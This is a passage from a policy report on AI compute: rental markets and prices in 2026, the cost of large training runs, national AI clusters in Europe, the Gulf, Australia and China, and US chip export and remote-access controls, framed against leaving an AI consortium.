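| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, and perhaps 16 million of those were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On those figures, the five developers used 38 per cent of working compute. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only 12 million were running and the developers' share was about half.

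Most of the remaining compute was probably busy too. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers train their own models, cloud companies run freely available ones for their customers, and other firms work on images, sound and biology. Some of these users would give up their chips if a government offered enough money. Others would not, such as Meta, which has no cloud business and whose recommendation systems support the advertising that funds everything else it does.

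The leading developers may also take a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

### What a customer can rent

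A customer with a credit card can rent a single chip by the hour, which is enough to run a small model or adjust an existing one. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections, because the model is too big for one chip and the chips constantly exchange results. The largest customers rent whole sites. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. Epoch AI puts the price at up to 15 billion dollars a year.

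The other large companies that rent out AI compute are the hyperscalers, apart from Meta, and the neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The best-known neoclouds are CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and IREN. Neoclouds give customers more sellers to choose from, but they partly depend on the large technology companies. Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. It provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's 2025 share sale. CoreWeave has since added Meta and Anthropic as customers.

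Lenders have encouraged this dependence. About 96 per cent of CoreWeave's debt carries 7 per cent interest because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Investors want 15 to 16 per cent on its ordinary bonds, which pay for its next data centres. A rich state with a good credit rating would therefore be a welcome customer, particularly if it signed for several years.

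Neoclouds also depend on Nvidia, which makes most of their chips and is sometimes their customer. It has a five-year contract to rent capacity from IREN, and it is working with several smaller firms to bring more than 600 megawatts of compute onto the market. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked in October how many of these companies Nvidia could support. If some failed, their creditors would presumably still want to rent out the chips, so the compute would remain available, though customers might have to move.

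The price depends heavily on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses company filings and analysts' estimates to compare how much landlords earn per megawatt of capacity each year.

| Commitment | Example | Million dollars per megawatt a year |
|---|---|---:|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about 40 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | 22–50 |
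| Three years | IREN's recent contracts | over 20 |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft | 9.7 |
| Five years | Nscale's average | 13.5 |
| Five years | IREN with Nvidia | 18.2–18.7 |

Some of the gap must come from differences in the chips and in the dates of the contracts, since rents rose sharply during 2026. But a state that left a consortium suddenly and rented a cluster for a few months would probably pay at least twice the rate of one that had signed a long contract before leaving.

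### Shortage and falling rents in 2026

For most of 2026, a new customer could rent very little compute at short notice, despite the existence of twenty million H100-equivalents and dozens of sellers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that every type of chip that cloud companies rented on demand was sold out early in the year, because customers who had chips would not give them up. Leading developers and hyperscalers had reserved almost all new capacity under contracts lasting up to five years.

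Buying chips was no quicker. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, said an order for 1,000 chips would take 12 to 15 months to arrive. The hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion on new capacity that year, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for the output of AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing three- to fourfold.

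Rents are hard to track because advertised prices can be far from what customers pay. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that in April private deals for the B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, averaged 3.82 dollars an hour, 27 per cent below the listed rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an H100 rented for 2.74 dollars an hour on an index of completed neocloud rentals, while the median advertised rate was 3.53 dollars. The index is the better guide to cost, although a few large private contracts could make up much of the market without appearing in it.

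All these measures rose for most of the year. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In early September, the trading platform Ornn recorded an hourly H100 rate of $3.28, up 22 per cent in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Companies that could not get newer chips were competing for older ones such as the H100, which was then four years old.

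Rents for the newest chips began falling first. Ornn's rate for the B300, the successor to the B200, peaked in mid-October and had fallen 24 per cent by late November, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. Rates for the B200 and the older H200 peaked in early November, then fell by about 9 and 16 per cent respectively. SpaceX cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from at least 15 dollars an hour to between 10 and 12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

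The extra supply came from several places. Nvidia's scheme with smaller cloud firms was about to add capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term tenants. A November US rule on remote access to chips also left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to overseas customers, without a tenant, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Some AI start-ups had rented too much and were quietly subletting servers that stood idle between training runs, including one start-up with a healthy business, according to brokers cited in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026).

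Rents fell from a very high peak, and Parekh reports that B200 rents in late November were still 48 per cent above their level in late August. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November rents fell again for the B300 but rose for the B200, H200 and H100. A state looking for compute that week would have found more available than in the summer, but at a higher price.

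### Did large clusters stay scarce?

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips that did not need fast links, but rising sharply for large clusters that had them. The investor Gavin Baker said that companies looking for 1,024 chips or more could not find enough even if they paid more than November's prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). If Musk and Baker are right, the price cuts did little to help anyone who wanted to train a large model.

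Both men have an interest in high rents, since Musk's company rents out computing capacity and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. But Musk was also trying to rent chips from others to run SpaceX's Grok models, so that the company could keep its unrented part of Colossus 2 entirely for training. He would consider only the latest chips that were already switched on. The fact that he advertised for them suggests they were hard to find.

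Other evidence suggests that large clusters were available to customers who could wait a few months. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about 5 dollars an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate. SemiAnalysis reported that buyers could secure 20,000 of the latest chips, GB300s, for February 2027 and negotiate the price. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10 per cent in November, the first monthly drop SemiAnalysis had recorded for most contracts.

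SpaceX's price cuts are also consistent with a market that was becoming more normal. Small customers had been paying more per chip than Anthropic and Google, and the cuts brought their rent down to about the same level. Musk's claim that rents for large linked clusters were rising is hard to check, because no public index tracks completed rentals of those clusters separately. Most likely, large clusters ready for immediate use stayed scarce, while tens of thousands of chips had become available for early 2027.

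A wait of two or three months for compute would only slightly inconvenience a state leaving a consortium. By comparison, Europe needed ten years to replace American launches with its own.

### What a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about twice as much compute as Grok 4 did in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a large training run it might achieve 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The number of chip-hours is therefore

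$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{15}\times 0.4\times 3{,}600}\approx 6.94\times 10^{8}$$

or about 694 million. To finish in 100 days, which is 2,400 hours, a developer would need about 289,000 H100s. At the October transaction price of 2.74 dollars an hour, the rent would come to 1.9 billion dollars. At the advertised rate of 3.53 dollars it would be about 2.4 billion.

Many governments could afford that. Finding the chips would be harder, even though 289,000 H100s are probably less than 2 per cent of the compute that was running at the end of 2025. The run would need almost all of Colossus 1, which already has a tenant. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up calculate about as fast as H100s, so the run would take about 19 months on those alone.

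Renting so many chips at once would also push up the price. At the rate in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, 15 billion dollars a year, 100 days would cost about 4.1 billion, more than twice the figure based on the index. This is a rough upper estimate for a cluster of this size, because the contract also covers part of Colossus 2 and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

The 1.9 billion dollars covers one run that works the first time, and leaves out staff, data, failed runs and experiments. Since final runs usually take less than half of a developer's research compute, the total cost would probably be above 3.8 billion dollars. A latecomer could save some of that by copying published methods. Baker expects the experimental share to grow, because AI systems that help with research will let teams run more experiments.

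Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP may also be too small to match the best models by late 2026. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 1.4 million H100s for 100 days, more than Anthropic was using for everything at the end of 2025, and would cost about 9.5 billion dollars at the same hourly rate. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, since each does the work of several H100s, but they rent for several times as much. Renting is therefore quite a good outside option for a state satisfied with matching last year's best models, but a much worse one for a state that wants to compete with the leading companies.

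### Training across several sites

A state that could not rent 289,000 chips in one place might rent them across several sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips hold copies of the model, train on different data and average their adjustments before the next step. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, every site has to send about 2 terabytes at each step. If the 100-day run had 300,000 steps, each would last about 29 seconds. Sending 2 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time. A connection a hundred times faster would take 1.6 seconds and cause only a small delay.

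Companies with their own fibre networks already train this way. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training run. Epoch AI concluded in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites. A developer renting from several owners would find this harder, because it would have to persuade each of them to install very fast connections to the others.

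Researchers have also found ways to train over slower connections. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in the example would need to communicate only once every four hours, and a delay of 160 seconds would hardly matter. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested the method on models with up to 10 billion weights and found that it compared better with ordinary training as the models grew. The largest current models are many times bigger, so this result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method would work for them.

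Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to divide among sites. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which each site can do independently before sending back the results. The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on chips that volunteers contributed over the internet. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used only about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs.

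A state leaving a consortium would probably have to rent a handful of clusters with tens of thousands of chips each. Every cluster would still need fast internal links, so the cheap capacity Musk described would be of little use for the main training run, though it could produce attempts for reinforcement learning. The state could avoid depending on a single provider, but it would probably still depend on American ones.

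## Building outside a consortium: national AI clusters

A member that left the consortium and rented compute would probably depend on American companies. Its government could instead build a cluster at home, as several governments are trying to do, but most of the clusters they have announced aren't running yet, and nearly all rely on American chips.

The table compares five programmes with the 289,000 H100-equivalents needed to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 100 days. Some figures are approximate conversions from chip counts or megawatts.

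| Programme | Owner | Chip suppliers | Working, H100-equivalents | Planned, H100-equivalents | Planned power and date |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| European Union | Public bodies now, mostly companies later | Nvidia now, mainly American makers later | 24,000 (largest machine) | 220,000, then 600,000 | 930 MW in all, first sites in 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Nvidia | None confirmed | 250,000, then 1.25 million | 200 MW in 2026, 1 GW undated |
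| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Nvidia, AMD | 1,100, plus some AMD chips | 70,000 for its own cloud | 35 MW by mid-2027 |
| Australia | Private companies | Nvidia | No total | Up to 2.5 million, if filled | Up to 2 GW by 2027 |
| China | Chinese companies | Huawei, Nvidia, AMD | Just over 1 million (end of 2025) | No total | No total |

### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European programme belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. This arrangement resembles a consortium, so a European state that relied on it would be leaving one shared facility for another.

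EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 "AI factories", which give small companies free support and access to EuroHPC's machines. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The 10²⁷ FLOP run would occupy all of JUPITER for more than three years. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers, and even if all 12 matched JUPITER, together they would have only 288,000 H100-equivalents.

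The planned "gigafactories" are larger. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. A medium-sized site must open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, while a large one must open with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Together, the seven would open with at least 220,000, about three-quarters of what the run needs. After expansion they would have 600,000, but spread across several countries. Bidders may exceed these minimums. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes in notes on the bids that a French group called AION eventually wants several clusters equivalent to 288,000 H100s, almost exactly enough for the run.

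None of the seven has been chosen. EuroHPC had planned to open bidding in "February 2026 or later" and opened it on 30 July. It then moved the November deadline to 3 December for the large sites and to February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that it moved the deadlines because some governments needed more time to find the money. The winners must begin operating within 18 months of signing their contracts, so the first sites should open in the second half of 2028. Their expansion depends on the EU budget that begins that year.

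EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to cost at least 4 to 5 billion euros. Reaching 289,000 H100-equivalents would take three or four full-size gigafactories, for a total of 12 to 20 billion euros. Renting enough chips for one run might cost 2 to 4 billion dollars, so building makes financial sense only for a state that would keep the cluster busy for years.

Companies will pay for most of the construction of the EU's AI gigafactories. The EU will buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match what it spends. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan 2026) reports that only about 1 billion euros of EU money is committed so far. Governments will thus be customers of the gigafactories, with some powers of oversight. If they want a whole machine for a large training run, the operator only has to offer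 it on a "best-efforts basis", so a state with a gigafactory on its territory couldn't count on having it to itself for 100 days.

### The Gulf projects

The largest Gulf project is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project and is paying for the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle will run the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025).

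The first 200 megawatts would hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to an estimate in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). A GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so this phase would equal roughly 250,000 H100s. It could complete the run in about 116 days if OpenAI and the other users gave up all their capacity.

In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that the first phase would be ready by September 2026. A press release of 17 November 2026, carried by IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described it as "supposed to be live this year". Its working capacity is best counted as zero until the operators announce that it is running. According to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*, G42 has not confirmed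 dates for the rest of the cluster.

War has also changed the UAE's plans. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE will now probably spread the wider 5-gigawatt campus across several sites and may put some of it underground. A single national cluster is easy to find and bomb, as Iran's enrichment plants were. Spreading out the chips would reduce that risk but make it harder to use them all for one training run.

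Saudi Arabia has a much bigger gap between plans and working machines. Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, expected to open data centres of up to 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* reported that 1.1 megawatts were working when Humain launched its Nvidia-based cloud at the end of August.

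Humain's next order is for about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with 14 megawatts planned to power them. At that ratio, 1.1 megawatts would power about 470 chips, or roughly 1,100 H100-equivalents, and the run would take more than 70 years on those chips. Humain also serves customers with AMD chips, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), but their capacity has not been announced.

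The order is part of an 84-megawatt expansion described in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer is to get 50 megawatts of it. The other 34 would bring Humain's own cloud from 1.1 megawatts now to the planned 35.1 by mid-2027. Over half of that would go to Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Even if each Rubin matches nine H100s, Humain's cloud would have about 70,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what the run needs.

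Humain's larger targets include deploying up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years. But Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* notes that some of those would be in the United States. The Saudi government would have no more control over the chips there than over rented chips.

### Australia and China

Australia is a middle-sized country where private companies are building the data centres. NVIDIA (2026) announced in September that eight local partners, including the neocloud IREN, would provide up to 2 gigawatts by 2027. If filled with GB300s at the same density as Stargate UAE, the sites would hold about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than eight times what the run needs. But the announced capacity is land, power and buildings designed to hold Nvidia's systems, not installed chips. It is intended for AI developers and start-ups, so an Australian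 government that wanted a cluster would have to outbid them or take the capacity by law.

Of these five, only China clearly has enough working compute. At the end of 2025, its companies had a little over a million H100-equivalents, more than three times the amount needed. That compute was spread across many companies and most of it was presumably in use, but Beijing is probably better placed than most governments to make them pool it.

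The domestic share of this compute is less clear, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups Huawei's Ascend chips with chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules, such as Nvidia's H20. For China to complete the run in 100 days without American chips, domestic chips would have to make up nearly 30 per cent of its total compute, and all of them would have to be available. Counting in H100-equivalents may also overstate the usefulness of slower chips, since a large run needs more of them and they spend more time exchanging results.

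### What "sovereign" means

Governments often call these clusters "sovereign", but different parties can control the land, the operating company, the chips, the software and the applicable law. EuroHPC defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" of a gigafactory. Its rules require the site to be in an EU country, a European-controlled company to lead the project, and staff inside the EU to do the critical work. The operator must also protect its data from foreign laws.

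The rules are looser about technology. Operators should have European software running within four years of opening, and EuroHPC encourages them to consider European chips when they expand. To secure hardware in the meantime, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

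American cloud companies can also be major customers of a gigafactory. They may run their own services on their part of it without meeting all the sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen all users of the site. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC in March 2026 to reject any bid in which a non-European cloud provider held a dominant position. The requirement for a European-controlled leader partly meets that request. But a gigafactory that sold most of its capacity to one American company would still depend on that company for its income.

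In Abu Dhabi, American companies operate American chips on Emirati land and in Emirati buildings. Saudi Arabia has kept control of its operating company, Humain, which has bought from several chip makers. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain has agreements with AMD, Qualcomm and the start-up Groq as well as Nvidia. Having several suppliers protects Humain if one of them fails or raises its prices, but offers little protection against a US government decision because all four are American.

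To get its chips, the UAE had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. The United States exercised this leverage without a consortium. A state that left a shared cluster to escape its partners' rules might have to accept American rules instead before it could import chips for its own cluster.

Having the chips at home still has some value, much as Iran saw an advantage in having any regional enrichment plant on its own soil. A supplier can't easily take back chips it has delivered, but it can refuse repairs, software updates and replacements, and the chips will be outdated within a few years. A government that had fallen out with Washington could therefore keep using its cluster for a while, though its position would get worse each year.

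A national cluster is a realistic alternative to a consortium mainly for a state whose dispute is with partners other than the United States. If two European members fell out, for example, either could probably still buy Nvidia chips. In a dispute with Washington, a cluster that was already running would give a state more time, but one still waiting for chips might never open. China is an exception to the extent that it can supply its own chips.

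### Building times for clusters and enrichment plants

Data centres are much quicker to build than enrichment plants. Work on Stargate UAE began in May 2025, so its first phase will have taken about 19 months if it opens at the end of 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Humain and its partner DataVolt began building at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, in August 2026. *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (Arab News, 2026) says the site will open in phases from the last quarter of 2027, but *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of 360MW AI data center in NEOM* (Gad, 2026) gives 2028 for the first 100 megawatts. Urenco has decades of experience and a proven centrifuge, but its New Mexico extension, also begun in August 2026, will produce nothing until 2032.

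In both comparisons, the builders can get the machines they need. Most states can't buy centrifuges, and Iran took 19 years to get from its first blueprints to a working cascade. If no one would sell a state AI chips, it would have to develop its own, and the time it takes to build a data centre, about 18 months, would be a poor guide to how long that might take.

A member that expected to leave a consortium could shorten the wait for its own cluster by first preparing the slow parts, such as grid connections. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund is lending Humain money for chips that use about 25 megawatts and for grid connections that could support 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). A state with buildings and power ready would only have to wait for chips, though in mid-2026 that could take over a year.

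Delay sets a state back more in AI than in enrichment because the compute needed to keep the same relative position grows each year. A first bomb needs the same amount of enrichment whether a state finishes its plant in 2006 or 2026. But if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a run in late 2028 would need 25 times as much compute to match the position of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in late 2026. That would take about 7 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days. Europe's seven gigafactories, at their minimum sizes after full expansion, would have about a twelfth of that capacity.

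## US controls on chips and remote access

AI chips are spread across many countries and owners, but only a handful of companies can design and make them, so states that rent compute or build their own clusters mostly rely on the same few suppliers. This is the main reply to the claim that compute is too widely available to control. The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, describes compute as one of the few inputs to AI that are scarce and that governments can control through the supply chain. China has plenty of data, factories and engineers, which no foreign government could withhold.

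### Who makes the chips

Nvidia and most of its competitors design AI chips, and other companies' factories, mainly in Taiwan, print the designs onto silicon. The factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost around 200 million dollars or more each. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The shares below are rounded and refer to 2025.

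| Stage | Main firms | Approximate share | Governments that can block exports |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia over 60% of AI compute sold | United States |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100%, over half from SK Hynix | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, United States |

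The United States appears in every row because it claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. Its foreign direct product rule extends this claim to advanced chips, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule still applies worldwide. The Dutch government has also used its own export controls, and has never licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

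Refusing to sell finished chips takes effect sooner than refusing to sell the machines that make them, because a factory without new lithography machines can keep running its old ones for years. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling annually, as it did in 2025, a state that held 5 per cent of it and received no more chips would hold less than 2 per cent after a year and about 0.6 per cent after two.

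Chip-making also seems much harder to copy than basic enrichment. Kemp counted 13 countries that developed centrifuges without outside help, whereas ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines.

### How renting stayed open

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. But a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still log in to them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

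In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier access for countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It would also have controlled exports of some model weights. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them.

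The announcement caused confusion about which older controls still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the 2023 requirement had remained in force. The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had.

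There was also a case for continuing to let Chinese companies rent American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that renting let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, protected the market share of American cloud companies and preserved leverage for later. That leverage would last only while Chinese developers kept renting American chips. If Washington cut them off, it would use that leverage but give them much more reason to find another supplier.

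### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

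The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access mainly by controlling the supply of chips to data-centre operators. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to any data centre abroad that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so this is not an outright ban.

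The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H100s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990\times 16}\approx 760$$

That is very low for a restriction aimed at advanced models. On 760 H100s, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about a century. The limit applies to a single site or to several that work together as one, so a Chinese developer could not avoid it by renting 700 chips in each of a provider's linked buildings. It might try renting from unconnected owners, but it would need about 380 of them to finish the run in 100 days, and connecting their sites for training could bring them under the rule.

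A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if, after its chips arrive, the centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Providers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The control exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat.

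The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

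Finally, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. A Chinese company will find it harder to rent the chips for training, but the export category created for weights no longer restricts it from obtaining a finished model.

### Options that remain

The rule makes renting compute a much worse outside option for Chinese companies, but it barely affects most other governments. A European state that left an AI consortium could still rent from American, European or Gulf providers, unless the United States had separately restricted that state's access.

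It might find renting easier, because any Chinese tenant that left would free compute for other customers. How many will leave is still unclear, since their providers can apply for licences. If Chinese tenants gave up 300 megawatts of Nvidia's GB300 chips, for example, at the density planned for Stargate UAE, they would free the equivalent of roughly 375,000 H100s, more than the 289,000 needed for the 100-day run. However, the chips might be older and spread over several sites.

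Singaporean or Brazilian companies, by contrast, would need an American licence to import chips for a national cluster, while an American cloud company could bring the same chips into either country under the reporting exemption. Either state could still rent compute, but the rules would push it towards American providers.

Some routes also remain open to Chinese companies. Chips already abroad will keep working, and the threat of future export restrictions matters less to an operator that does not plan to expand. The new control applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment explains that BIS's powers do not cover sales to American companies operating in the United States, even those with foreign parents. In May 2026 Congress was debating the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to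 include remote access.

### Loans, landlords and enforcement

Lenders reacted within days because a data centre that loses its chips or its main tenant may be unable to repay its debt. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that four loans totalling 7.8 billion dollars faced delays, extra checks or missing lenders, though none had been cancelled. The largest, for 6.6 billion dollars, was to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to that loan making Bridge responsible for following American export controls.

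By 4 December, lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to show an American export licence before they could draw money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). The banks were thus giving BIS some help with enforcement that it had not requested. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings thought that lenders and operators would stay wary of new projects even if Washington reversed its decision immediately.

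The effect on construction is less clear. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, who said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. But the former manager also said that operators had signed for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and could still profit after paying a penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might therefore not have been built even without the controls.

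Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known links to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. The gap matters because enforcing the rule depends on landlords and exporters finding out who their customers are and who owns them.

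Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are even less certain. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure is nearly half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, which is hard to believe when so many other customers were competing for it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign compute makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026, according to Garcia Herrero. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at about an eighth of the world's compute, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Together, these imply about 575,000 rented H100-equivalents, slightly below the bottom of the essay's range.

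If the true figure is near 575,000, the rule could cut off a useful part of China's training capacity but would leave it with most of its compute. Inspectors will also struggle to police the exemption for recommender systems, because a company could use its chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model on them at night.

The Megaspeed case shows how easily earlier controls may have failed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Singapore company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. On 24 November Washington put Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data-centre operators not to serve them. The blacklisting shows that Washington can act against a suspected intermediary, but it came after the chips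 had been sold.

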